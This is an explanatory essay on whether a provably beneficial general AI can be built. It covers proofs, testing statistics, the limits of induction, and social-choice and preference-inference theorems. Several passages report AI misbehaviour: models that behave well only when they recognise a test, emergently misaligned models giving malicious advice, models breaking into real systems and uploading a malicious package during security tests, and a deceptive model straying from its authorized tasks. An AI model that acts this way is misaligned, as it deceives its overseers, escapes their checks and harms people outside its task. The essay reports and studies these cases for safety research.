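# Can a provably beneficial general AI be built, and what would a failure to build one show?

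## What would it mean to prove that a general AI is beneficial?

A general AI, or AGI, is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all of those tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, or what is good for people. (The two can differ, since some users intend harm.)

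Developers mostly judge alignment by testing how a system behaves. Some researchers have aimed for a stronger standard, a mathematical proof, completed before anyone relies on the system, that running it will benefit people. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls such systems "provably beneficial". Because every proof starts from assumptions, the term means that a system can be proved to benefit people if certain stated assumptions about the system, the people and the world are true.

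### Where the aim came from

The aim predates Russell's name for it. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001), a co-founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defined "Friendly AI" as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He meant this to hold however capable those systems became. That ruled out any method that depends on the AI being unintelligent or misinformed, because such a method might work for a while and would then fail completely. But the definition only describes behaviour, and a few pages later he admitted that he had not yet answered what counts as friendly.

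A mathematical version came in a mailing-list post. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Technical definitions of FAI*, proposed that Friendliness should be an invariant, meaning a property that stays true through every change, and that designers should be able to prove that a self-improving system obeys it. He split the work into four problems:

1. Find a class of invariants for which such proofs are possible.
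2. Design a system that proves it keeps its own invariant.
3. Find a checkable way to translate a human intention into an invariant.
4. Intend something good.

He hoped for near-certainty about the transistors and would have settled for something like 90% on the translation. He also recognized that a proof could succeed and still be worthless. Suppose the invariant is "maximize the reward channel", and the reward channel is a button people press when pleased. The system might redefine the channel as an internal counter and run it up. It would still satisfy the theorem, but "you would have proved something unhelpful". A year earlier, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) had rated keeping an invariant as relatively straightforward in theory. He thought the hard part was framing one that does not wipe out the human species.

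Russell, who came to the problem from mainstream AI research, gave a three-step plan in his January 2017 slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*. The first step is to define a formal problem, F, and assume that the robot solves it arbitrarily well. The second is to prove the "desired theorem", which is that the human is provably better off with the robot. The third is to move the theory gradually towards reality. The assumption in the first step matters because, if the theorem holds for a perfect solver of F, making the robot more intelligent won't invalidate it, and all the difficulty is in choosing F.

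In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell studied very simple assistance games, models in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing them fully. He reported that in some of these models the person's expected reward is higher when the robot is available, whatever the person's preferences are. He described the models' assumptions as reasonable "if not strictly true". Slides on the Future of Life Institute's website (2019) include the line "Theorem: robot is provably beneficial" next to a model with one human, one robot and one off switch.

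Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) describes a more ambitious theorem about a machine with specified components, connections and learning rules. It would establish that, with very high probability, the machine's behaviour comes very close in value, for people, to the best that any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities could achieve. The theorem should still hold however clever the components become. Russell included "very high" and "very close" because stronger guarantees are seldom possible for a machine that learns, and he added that researchers are a long way from proving such a theorem about really intelligent machines in the real world.

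These theorems set quite different standards. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* cites a result that a robot solving an assistance game has "non-negative value to humans", given certain assumptions about the robot's initial beliefs. A robot that never moves also meets this standard, if it costs nothing. "Better off with the robot" is a higher standard, and "close to the best possible" is far higher.

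### What goes into a proof

A thermostat that reads the room temperature once a minute can illustrate the parts. Its *system description* is the rule that it runs the heater for the next minute if the reading is below 20 °C and otherwise leaves the heater off.

The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Here it has three clauses. Over a minute with the heater on, the room warms by at most half a degree and does not cool. Over a minute with the heater off, it cools by at most half a degree and does not warm. The sensor is never wrong by more than 0.2 degrees.

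The *specification* is a precise statement of what the system must do. In this example, the true temperature must be between 19 and 21 °C at every reading.

The remaining part is the *argument*. Suppose the room is in range now. If the heater goes on, the room warms, so it cannot fall below 19. The sensor read below 20, so the true temperature is below 20.2, and a minute later it is below 20.7. If the heater stays off, the room cools, so it cannot rise above 21. The sensor read 20 or more, so the true temperature is at least 19.8, and a minute later it is at least 19.3. In both cases the room is still in range a minute later, and by the same reasoning a minute after that, for as long as the assumptions hold. A proof assistant, which is software such as Lean that checks every step of a proof written in its language, could confirm all of this.

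If the temperature sensor sticks at 15 °C, the heater runs all night and the room overheats, but the proof is still correct. If someone opens a window in January, the room cools with the heater on, so the world model is false. If someone in the room has a fever and wants it at 16 °C, the specification is wrong. If an electrician has wired the heater backwards, the system description is wrong. Checking the proof again would not help in any of these cases.

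*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, gives the general version of this scheme. It describes the AI system as a *policy*, a function that takes everything the system has observed and done so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. The world model takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, rather than a single one, because the modellers may not know which distribution is right. The specification gives the policy a score between 0 and 1 within that world model, and a verifier computes or estimates the score. Ideally the verifier also produces a proof certificate that other people can audit.

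A proof needs a world model to cover what happens outside the machine. Without one, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, a verifier can check only which outputs follow from which inputs, not how those outputs affect people. They also note that engineers routinely write specifications like the thermostat's, for example to guarantee that the controller of a drone or robot keeps it within a safe region. Open-ended settings are more difficult. For example, a requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice calls for a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who takes it and what happens next.

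### The general form of a guarantee

For a general AI, a measure of how well people do replaces the temperature range, and a high probability usually has to replace certainty. The guarantee then reads: if assumptions A hold, the probability of an outcome at least as good as b is at least 1 − δ. In symbols,

Pr(V ≥ b | A) ≥ 1 − δ.

V is the value of the outcome for people, as the specification measures it. The minimum acceptable value is b, and δ is the largest chance the proof allows that V falls below b. For the thermostat, V is 1 if the room stays in range and 0 if it does not, b is 1, and δ is 0.

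Researchers can easily produce an impressive-looking guarantee of this form by setting b low or by putting most of what needed proving into A. So people learn very little from hearing that an AI has been proved beneficial unless they also know the bar b and the assumptions A.

People deciding whether to switch a system on also want to know the probability of a good outcome with no "if" attached. It follows from the guarantee that

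Pr(V ≥ b) ≥ Pr(A) × (1 − δ).

If the engineers are 90% sure of their assumptions and have proved the rest with δ at one in a thousand, they can count on a good outcome with probability just under 90%. Cutting δ to one in a billion barely changes that figure. Pr(A) has to come from observation, experiment and judgement, not from the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple version that accounts for time. If a policy provably meets its specification over n steps within the world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the policy should meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that bound is about 37%.

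The people most associated with the aim have conceded all this for years. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) gives two reasons why no AI can be "provably friendly" in the strongest sense: the specification may leave out something people care about, and the proof may contain a mistake. In 2007, for example, a team of cryptographers published a digital signature scheme with a four-page security proof. Two years later, other researchers showed that the scheme was easy to break because the proof had an error that nobody had caught. Proof assistants now make such errors much less likely, but they don't help with incomplete specifications. MIRI thought specification was much harder for friendliness than for security because it involves a lot of philosophy. MIRI's slogan was that a system proved correct might work and an unproved one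 definitely won't. The argument about proofs supports only the first half of that slogan, and the second half is a guess about how hard the problem is.

### A proof about the machine or about the world

Yudkowsky had in mind a narrower theorem than Russell's, and readers often missed this. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel at first described him as wanting to prove what an AI would do to the universe. Yudkowsky objected in a comment that the proof "isn't proof of a physically good outcome", and Goertzel (2010) revised the post, *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI*, to quote him. The proof would cover only what happens inside a computer's processor, where events are highly deterministic, so it would be a proof about the AI's cognitive processes. Roughly, the theorem would state that the AI will try to maximize a particular goal function, given its beliefs, and will preserve this whole property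 (including the clause about preserving it) as it modifies itself. Yudkowsky's earlier *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) also limits the guarantee to the criterion by which the AI searches for actions, "rather than external consequences", and requires it to survive a billion self-modifications in a row.

In terms of the thermostat example, this shrinks the world model to a computer chip. This helps, because the assumptions are then few and engineers can test them. But the theorem is no longer about people. To conclude that people are better off, we need two more premises. The goal function must rank outcomes by how good they are for people, and the AI's beliefs and abilities must be good enough for it to succeed at what it tries to do.

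Goertzel distinguished internal Friendliness from physical Friendliness with a deliberately extreme example. If aliens annihilated any planet that produced a being with an IQ over 1000, a machine that intelligent would get everyone killed even if it were perfectly Friendly internally. He also argued that any proof of physical Friendliness would rest on the physics of its day, and that physicists of the 1800s could have "proved" nuclear weapons impossible in the same sense. He preferred to aim for "predictably beneficial" AI, which is likely to benefit people given what is known at the time and reasonable assumptions.

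His objection applies to Russell's theorem as well. The theorem models humans mathematically, and someone still has to show that real humans resemble the model closely enough. Under either approach, it is hard to determine how much a proof about software can establish about the physical world.

### Three questions, and three words

Arguments about provable benefit tend to run together three questions that have separate answers.

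- Is the aim *coherent*? That is, does anything definite count as success?
- Is it *possible in principle*? Could a system and its proof exist at all, given unlimited skill and patience?
- Can people achieve it *in practice and in time*, before someone builds a general AI without a proof?

A goal can be clearly defined and possible in principle without anyone having achieved it. Perfect play at chess is an example. It is possible in principle because the game is finite, but nobody has achieved it because there are far too many positions to search.

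Yudkowsky himself now leans towards no on one version of the second question. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares write that a literal proof that a superintelligence will be good is "probably not possible even in principle", because any proof about the real world depends on how the world works, and people may be wrong about that. This is consistent with what he told Goertzel in 2010. The argument rules out only a guarantee that makes no assumptions, which hardly anyone in this literature was asking for. The thermostat has a guarantee with its assumptions stated, and whether a general AI could have a meaningful guarantee of that kind is still open.

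"Beneficial", "reliably beneficial" and "provably beneficial" also need keeping apart. A system is beneficial if people do well with it running. It is reliably beneficial if they would do well under the whole range of conditions it is likely to meet, over a long period, and not by luck. It is provably beneficial if someone has a proof of this under stated assumptions. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* asks for two of these things separately: a design that will reliably pursue a set of objectives, and a "solid formal understanding" of why anyone's confidence in the system is justified. (Reliability of that sort is neutral about whether the objectives are any good.)

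A system can be beneficial even if nobody has proved that it is. A correct sorting program puts every list in order whether or not anyone has verified it, and a general AI could serve people well for centuries even if nobody had been able to show beforehand that it would. A system can also have a proof and still not be beneficial, like the thermostat with the jammed sensor.

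## Why ask for a proof when systems can be tested?

The thermostat's proof covers every reading the sensor could return. An engineer who tests the thermostat learns only about the readings that came up and has to infer the rest. For most software that inference is good enough, because the bugs that testing misses are a nuisance and programmers fix them. Testing also needs no mathematical model of the world, since the tester runs the system and looks at what happens. So anyone who wants a proof for a general AI has to explain why testing isn't enough.

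### What a clean record is worth

If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on p at the value that makes this chance 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n.

By the rule of three, after n tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The rule is a standard tool in drug safety, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial has a particular side effect, as many as one patient in 1,000 might still get it.

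To show that a system fails less than once in a million uses, testers need about three million trials without a failure, all independent and all representative of real use. Even that rate may be too high, because a system that answers a billion requests a day would still fail a thousand times a day.

Small tests are much less strict than they look. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) tested robot skills for 100 episodes each and failed any skill that triggered even one safety abort. A skill that aborts in 1% of episodes has a 37% chance of passing. Seven skills passed, and one later aborted in use.

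Clean test results can be strong evidence against common failures, but they are weaker evidence against rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 clean prompts are enough to test for a 1% rate of harmful answers, since a model with that rate would pass them all less than 5% of the time. But a model that gives one harmful answer in 100,000 would still have a 37% chance of getting through 100,000 prompts without one. Test prompts also tend to come in families of near-copies, which carry less information than independent prompts. With 25 prompts per family and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each, a set of prompts is about as informative as an independent set 29% of its size. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

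Cleverer tests can be more informative. Kaur imagines a red team (people who try to provoke bad behaviour) that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign by that team is as informative as about 4,400 ordinary prompts aimed at a one-in-a-thousand harm. But the evaluators have to know the 90% figure, and measuring it requires a model already known to be dangerous in the relevant way. They may not have such a model for the worst things a general AI might do.

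### What reliability engineers found

Aircraft engineers had met this problem decades earlier. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a typical requirement for flight software, that it have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets this requirement fails about once in ten billion hours. Engineers testing a single copy should expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure, and 114 years even if they run ten thousand copies at once.

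Engineers make software more reliable by fixing the bugs they find in testing, but common bugs show up first, and the rare ones that remain can take too long to find. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first fix and below 0.1% after the sixth. They extended the trend and found that the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but that finding the twenty-third bug would take about 340,000 years. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

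Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an observer should believe about a program that has never failed. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of at least t more hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for some time without failure therefore has an even chance of running that long again without failure, and about a 9% chance of running ten times as long. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, an observer has to have already watched the program run for a billion hours without failure. Any greater confidence has to come from what the observer believed before the test. In one example, an observer who can test for only a thousand hours and wants a median time to failure of a million hours has to believe in that million-hour median before testing begins.

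A developer's good record could justify some prior confidence, but not much. If a method has worked all n times it was tried, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten well-behaved models would give a 92% chance that the eleventh behaves well, and only if the eleventh is the same sort of system as the other ten. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that nobody had a convincing measure of similarity for software.

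The best reason to want a proof is that it could justify confidence in a system over periods too long to test. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that proving the absence of bugs is evidence that a program is perfect, not evidence that it has some particular low failure rate. If engineers are 90% sure that a program contains no dangerous fault, they can give it at least a 90% chance of running safely for a thousand hours, or for a billion, provided that conditions stay as they assumed. No feasible amount of testing could support such a claim on its own.

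Neither of them thought proofs would settle the matter. In 1993 they noted that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, and they thought there were no problems for which proofs gave practically complete assurance. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. They also objected to readers who had taken a fixed numerical limit from their earlier paper. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, and the main doubt was now whether the test equipment could be trusted to spot a failure.

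Regulators certified the aircraft anyway, based on good engineering practice. That may have been reasonable, because investigators can find the cause of a crash and airlines can ground the fleet, so society can live with some software whose reliability nobody has demonstrated. The case for demanding more from a general AI depends on whether people could still find the cause and take the system out of service after its worst failures.

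### When the system can recognize a test

The rule of three assumes that the trials are representative, which is hard to arrange even for ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. Kaur makes the general point that finding no harm in tests on one distribution of inputs puts no limit on the harm rate under a different distribution, unless an added assumption connects the two.

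When ordinary software behaves differently in tests than in use, the cause is usually an accident, but it can be deliberate. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized emissions tests and ran the pollution controls properly only during them. An AI that can tell tests from use could do something similar without anyone programming it to. It wouldn't have to intend to deceive anyone, since training that rewards good behaviour in test-like settings may produce good behaviour only in those settings.

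Suppose a model misbehaves at some rate p in real use but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 99% of tests. Then only 1% of the trials provide evidence about p. Three million clean trials provide only as much evidence as 30,000 unrecognized ones, and the upper bound on p rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If the model recognizes every test, the trials put no bound on p. The model might misbehave in a tenth of its real tasks and still have a perfect test record, and more tests of the same kind would not help. Testers would have to disguise the tests better, study what the model does in actual use, or find a way to see what it is computing.

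### Does finite evidence ever suffice?

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argues in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Scientific American, January 2025) that no amount of testing can establish that a language model is aligned. A model might have learned to tell humans the truth, or it might have learned to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and to lie after that. Every observation before that date fits both rules equally well. There are infinitely many rules of the second type, he says, so researchers can never know which rule a model has learned until it misbehaves. Arvan applies this argument to research on models' internal workings as well as to behavioural tests, and he concludes that alignment is "a fool's errand".

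His date has now passed, which eliminates one bad rule and leaves all the ones with later dates. Nelson Goodman made this old puzzle about induction famous with the word "grue", which applies to things that are green if examined before a certain date and otherwise blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue.

But the same reasoning would undermine almost everything people know. *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible* applies it to gravity, which has worked every year so far. That record also fits a theory in which gravity stops next year, another in which it stops the year after, and so on forever. People reasonably prefer the simpler theory that gravity will keep working. But the essay argues that we can't safely make the same assumption about language models, because of the way they learn.

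That reply may be right about language models, but making it means giving up the argument from infinity. A large number of alternatives doesn't make them probable. We can give the good rule a probability of 99%, the first bad rule 0.5%, the second 0.25%, and keep halving. The infinitely many bad rules then have a total probability of 1%. Whether 99% is the right figure depends on which rules training tends to produce, and researchers have to find that out by experiment.

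We also trust other people on finite evidence. A babysitter with excellent references might have learned to be kind to children only until some future date. Arvan partly accepts the comparison, and says that AI can be "adequately aligned" only in the way people are, through policing, military force and social incentives. But our evidence that police deter crime is also finite, so if finite evidence could never support a prediction about behaviour, it could not support his remedy either.

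Arvan is right about the narrower point that test results support a prediction only when combined with a premise about how the system will behave in new situations. For people, that premise has strong support, because billions of similar people have lived and any one person has limited power to do harm. It has much less support for a new kind of AI. As Arvan points out, no safety test has ever put a language model in actual control of humanity.

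A proof avoids his argument when it starts from the program instead of from samples of its behaviour. A person can read the thermostat's rule and see that it contains no clause about January 2026, but nobody can yet read a large neural network that way. Also, no single algorithm could answer such questions about behaviour for every possible program.

### What models did in 2025 and 2026

How training carries over is an empirical question, and the results so far are mixed. Schneier on Security's *"Emergent Misalignment" in LLMs* (2025) reproduces the abstract of one alarming experiment. Researchers trained models on the narrow task of writing insecure code without telling the user. When given prompts unrelated to code, the models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and asserted that AI should enslave humans. They did so inconsistently, and sometimes acted aligned. A test of coding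 alone would have missed most of this behavior.

Good behaviour can spread as well. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas (*Teaching Claude Why*, May 2026). The models' own misbehaviour on a test built around fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. When the researchers trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its score improved but its results on separate audits did not. These findings count against the idea that training picks a rule at random from everything that fits the data. They also show how easily a developer can spoil a test by training on it.

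The results do not establish a dependable method. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Some failures happened outside the laboratory. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, but still judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and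 pursued their tasks recklessly.

These models did harm in the real world while believing they were in a test. People who worry about test recognition usually imagine instead a model that behaves well because it thinks it is being watched. The incidents also give reason to doubt that proofs would have prevented them, since a proof that the tests were harmless would probably have wrongly assumed that the test machines were offline.

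Testing does sometimes stop a bad model. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. A failed test is much easier to interpret than a passed one. OpenAI had seen the model misbehave and could act on that without running three million trials.

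Researchers who know this evidence well still disagree about what it implies. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quotes a 2023 statement by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, that existing alignment techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". Leike, who later moved to Anthropic, has become more hopeful, and he titled his 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved but it increasingly looks solvable*. His colleague Evan Hubinger titled a 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. In September 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety, Hubinger judged current models low-risk but put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%.

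Those two judgements are consistent. Researchers can test the models they have, and the 10% is mostly about models that don't exist yet.

### The older dispute

People were arguing about what to do without a proof long before there were any such models to test. In an October 2010 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Ben Goertzel argued against what he called the "Scary Idea" of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. The idea was that progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. Goertzel had held the title of director of research at the Singularity Institute, which had also helped to fund his open-source AGI project, OpenCog.

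He complained that he could find no clear written argument for the idea, so he assembled one from four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably be unfriendly to people.
2. Human values are fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon drift into having no respect for them.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself very quickly, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
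4. Unless that process starts from a provably friendly design, it will very probably end badly.

Goertzel found the first premise plausible and doubted the rest. He wrote that showing something scary is possible is very different from showing that it is likely. Human values had changed a great deal and seemed to him fairly robust. He thought an AGI could improve itself rapidly, but only after it had plainly reached the level of a very intelligent person, and that it would reach that level gradually. He had no strong sense of how likely the fourth premise was, and he expected experiments with early AGIs to reveal what the odds depend on.

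Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, later summarized a fuller argument that an AGI would not need to be hostile to be dangerous. Extra resources and continued existence are useful for almost any goal, so a powerful system that was merely indifferent to people might take what they need to live. This is a reason to expect trouble from a system with the wrong goals, but the Scary Idea also requires that only a proof could give a system the right ones, which the argument doesn't show. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, renews Goertzel's complaint, objecting that they neither state their premises clearly nor offer a theory that data could refute.

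Goertzel also doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AGI. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that he thought might qualify, but it would need far too much computing power to be practical. He suspected that any general intelligence running on realistic hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable. In Overcoming Bias' *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that one unnoticed machine would take over the world within a month, and thought that even if one did, its makers had only a remote chance of constraining it with a provably friendly design. He still expected competition to produce machines with values unlike ours in any case.

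What Goertzel wanted was to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their ethics by experiment, develop a theory, and only then decide whether to go further. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, turned this into a programme. They thought that a guarantee was unachievable, said they would love to be proven wrong, and aimed for AGIs "significantly more likely than not to be Friendly". Their nine recommendations were:

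1. Engineer the AGI so that it can acquire ethical knowledge of different kinds and integrate it.
2. Teach it ethics through rich interaction, suited to its stage of development.
3. Give it a stable, hierarchical system of goals.
4. Keep the early stages of self-improvement slow, with people closely involved.
5. Link it tightly to the "Global Brain", the collective intelligence of people and their networks.
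6. Foster discussion that builds consensus between people with very different views.
7. Create a community of AGIs that support one another.
8. Develop AGI software and the theory of AGI ethics together, at a measured pace.
9. Develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later.

The ninth looks out of place in a list of precautions. They reasoned that delay would let technical infrastructure accumulate until people with little interest in ethics could build an AGI by brute force. They also expected any ban to fail, because some countries would continue development and the others would struggle to detect it.

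"Significantly more likely than not" is a low standard for something that might kill everyone. A 75% chance of a Friendly AGI would arguably meet it. Goertzel could accept odds like that more easily than the Singularity Institute because he thought waiting would also do harm. People die every day of diseases that an AGI might cure, and other dangerous technologies keep advancing. He was also counting on early mistakes being small enough to learn from. If they are, experiments can gradually improve the odds, though they can never show that the chance of failure is as low as one in a billion. The Singularity Institute feared that an early system could improve itself beyond anyone's control before the experimenters had learned enough.

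## Is "a good outcome for humanity" definite enough to aim at?

Goertzel and the Singularity Institute disagreed about what odds of a good outcome to insist on. Stating any such odds requires a measure of how good an outcome is, which is the V in the general form of a guarantee. The thermostat's V took one line to write, but nobody has written a V for humanity, and several theorems seem to show that nobody can.

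### When people want different things

Suppose a town can afford one new building, and three residents rank the options from best to worst:

- Ana: park, library, clinic
- Ben: library, clinic, park
- Chloe: clinic, park, library

Suppose an AI is to build a park, a library or a clinic for a town of three people. Ana and Chloe prefer the park to the library, Ana and Ben prefer the library to the clinic, and Ben and Chloe prefer the clinic to the park. Whichever one the AI builds, a majority would have preferred one of the others.

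The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that this is not just a defect of majority voting. His theorem covers every rule that takes people's rankings of three or more options and returns a single ranking for the group. He set these conditions:

1. The rule works for any rankings people might have.
2. The group ranking compares every pair of options and never runs in a circle.
3. If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y.
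4. The group ranking of x against y depends only on how people rank x against y.
5. No single person's preferences always decide the result.

For any finite group of two or more people, no rule meets all five.

An AI designer can avoid this problem in some ways that a returning officer can't. Eckersley (2019) notes in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that the theorem assumes different people's preferences can't be compared, and that an AI system might not have to make this assumption. Suppose each resident scores the buildings out of 10. Ana gives the park 10, the library 9 and the clinic 0. Ben gives the library 10, the clinic 4 and the park 0. Chloe gives the clinic 10, the park 5 and the library 4. The library wins with 23 points, against 15 for the park and 14 for the clinic, and there is no circle.

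But someone has to decide what a 10 means. If we multiply all of Chloe's scores by ten, on the grounds that she needs a building more than the others do, the clinic wins easily. The choices she makes for herself would stay the same, so we can't tell from her behaviour which scale is right.

Designers could also drop the fifth condition by building an assistant that serves one person, though this is hardly a good outcome for humanity. Or they could relax the second and leave some pairs unranked. A rule that ranks x above y only when everyone agrees would not rank the park, the library and the clinic against each other, but it would still rank all three above burning the town down.

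### How many people, and how happy

Eckersley sees a worse problem in decisions that affect who will exist, because there may be no satisfactory trade-off. He draws on the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who proved a series of impossibility theorems about ranking populations. One of the simplest can start from a million people with excellent lives, all at welfare level 100.

1. Raise the million to 101, and add a vast number of people at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living. This doesn't seem to make things worse. Everyone who was already there gains, and the newcomers have lives worth living.
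2. Put everyone at level 2. If the added crowd is large enough, this doesn't seem worse either, since nearly everyone gains and the inequality is gone.
3. Raise everyone to level 3, which is plainly better.

So the crowd at level 3 is better than the original million. But many people also believe that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living. If the original million is such a population, these two claims contradict each other. Each of the four judgements is attractive, but no complete, consistent ranking can satisfy them all.

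A utility function gives every outcome a number, which produces a complete, consistent ranking, so it must violate at least one of the four judgements. Eckersley therefore argues that a powerful AI should not maximise a single fixed utility function. Learning the function from people doesn't help, he says, because the same conflict will appear in the choices of the people supervising the training. A weighted mix of total and average wellbeing doesn't help either, because weights that look sensible for today's population could let the total dominate the average if technology allowed a much larger population. Some philosophers give up one of the judgements, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build their choice into a machine while people still disagree about it.

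He proposes that the machine's objective leave some comparisons open. One way is to use a partial ordering, in which two outcomes can be incomparable. At least two comparisons in the circle have to stay open, because if only one did, the other three together would settle it in the wrong direction.

The other way is to attach probabilities, so that the machine assigns, say, a 70% chance to one outcome being better than another. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the n judgements in a circle, so their probabilities of being wrong must add up to at least 1, and at least one of those probabilities must be 1/n or more. For the four judgements above, the machine must assign at least one of them a 25% or greater chance of being wrong.

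Neither version settles what the machine should do when it is torn. Eckersley lists doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and looking for a clearer option, and admits that none is ideal. He also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives would not try to disempower others unless those others threatened a wide range of goals. That is unproved, and it can't follow from uncertainty alone. A machine that averages over several utility functions and maximises the average is maximising one utility function after all. (It may behave differently if it expects to learn more about what people want.)

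The theorem concerns imaginary populations of enormous size, but Eckersley argues that designers already face milder versions of the problem. A system that helps a hospital allocate doctors' time and laboratory tests has to trade off how long people live, how well they live and whether they can have children.

### Telling wants from mistakes

Even when a machine serves only one person, it has to find out what that person wants, and people often act against their own interests. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour, mistakes included. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R), and must infer R from it.

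In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her hand is very strong and loses only if Bob holds both of the remaining tens, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. Perhaps she wants the money and is relying on the odds that Bob's hand is weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think he is confident because he has the tens. Both explanations predict that she will call, even though they assume she wants opposite things.

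Watching Alice in other games would normally help. But suppose the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation. The following accounts still fit perfectly:

- Alice wants to win, and plays fairly well.
- Alice wants to lose, and is as bad at losing as the first Alice is good at winning.
- Alice wants nothing, and just happens to act this way.
- Alice wants to perform exactly the actions she performs, so she never makes a mistake.

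Preferring the simplest theory, as people do with gravity, doesn't work here. The second account is the first with two minus signs added, so it is almost exactly as simple. The last two are about as short as a description of Alice's behaviour can be. A realistic account has to be longer, because it must include all her biases, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price she will pay for chocolate. (Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the strange accounts are simple. They argue only informally that the realistic one is complex.)

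To infer what Alice wants, the observer needs normative assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake. A common one is that people usually pick the better option and make mistakes at random. This rules out the possibility that Alice is trying to lose, but it fails when mistakes are systematic. The observer would conclude that a smoker who has failed to quit a hundred times loves smoking. Researchers have therefore added specific biases to the model, such as giving too little weight to the future. Another approach is to examine Alice's brain. If it works out the odds from the cards, she is probably trying to win the money, but this inference requires knowing which brain activity represents the cards.

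People judge one another's wants and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must already share assumptions of this kind. Weak assumptions are enough to rule out the absurd accounts. The details are harder to settle, because people differ about what is rational and change their minds when someone argues with them. A proof of benefit would have to include these normative assumptions among its stated assumptions, A, and observing more behaviour could not test them.

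### What an objective leaves out

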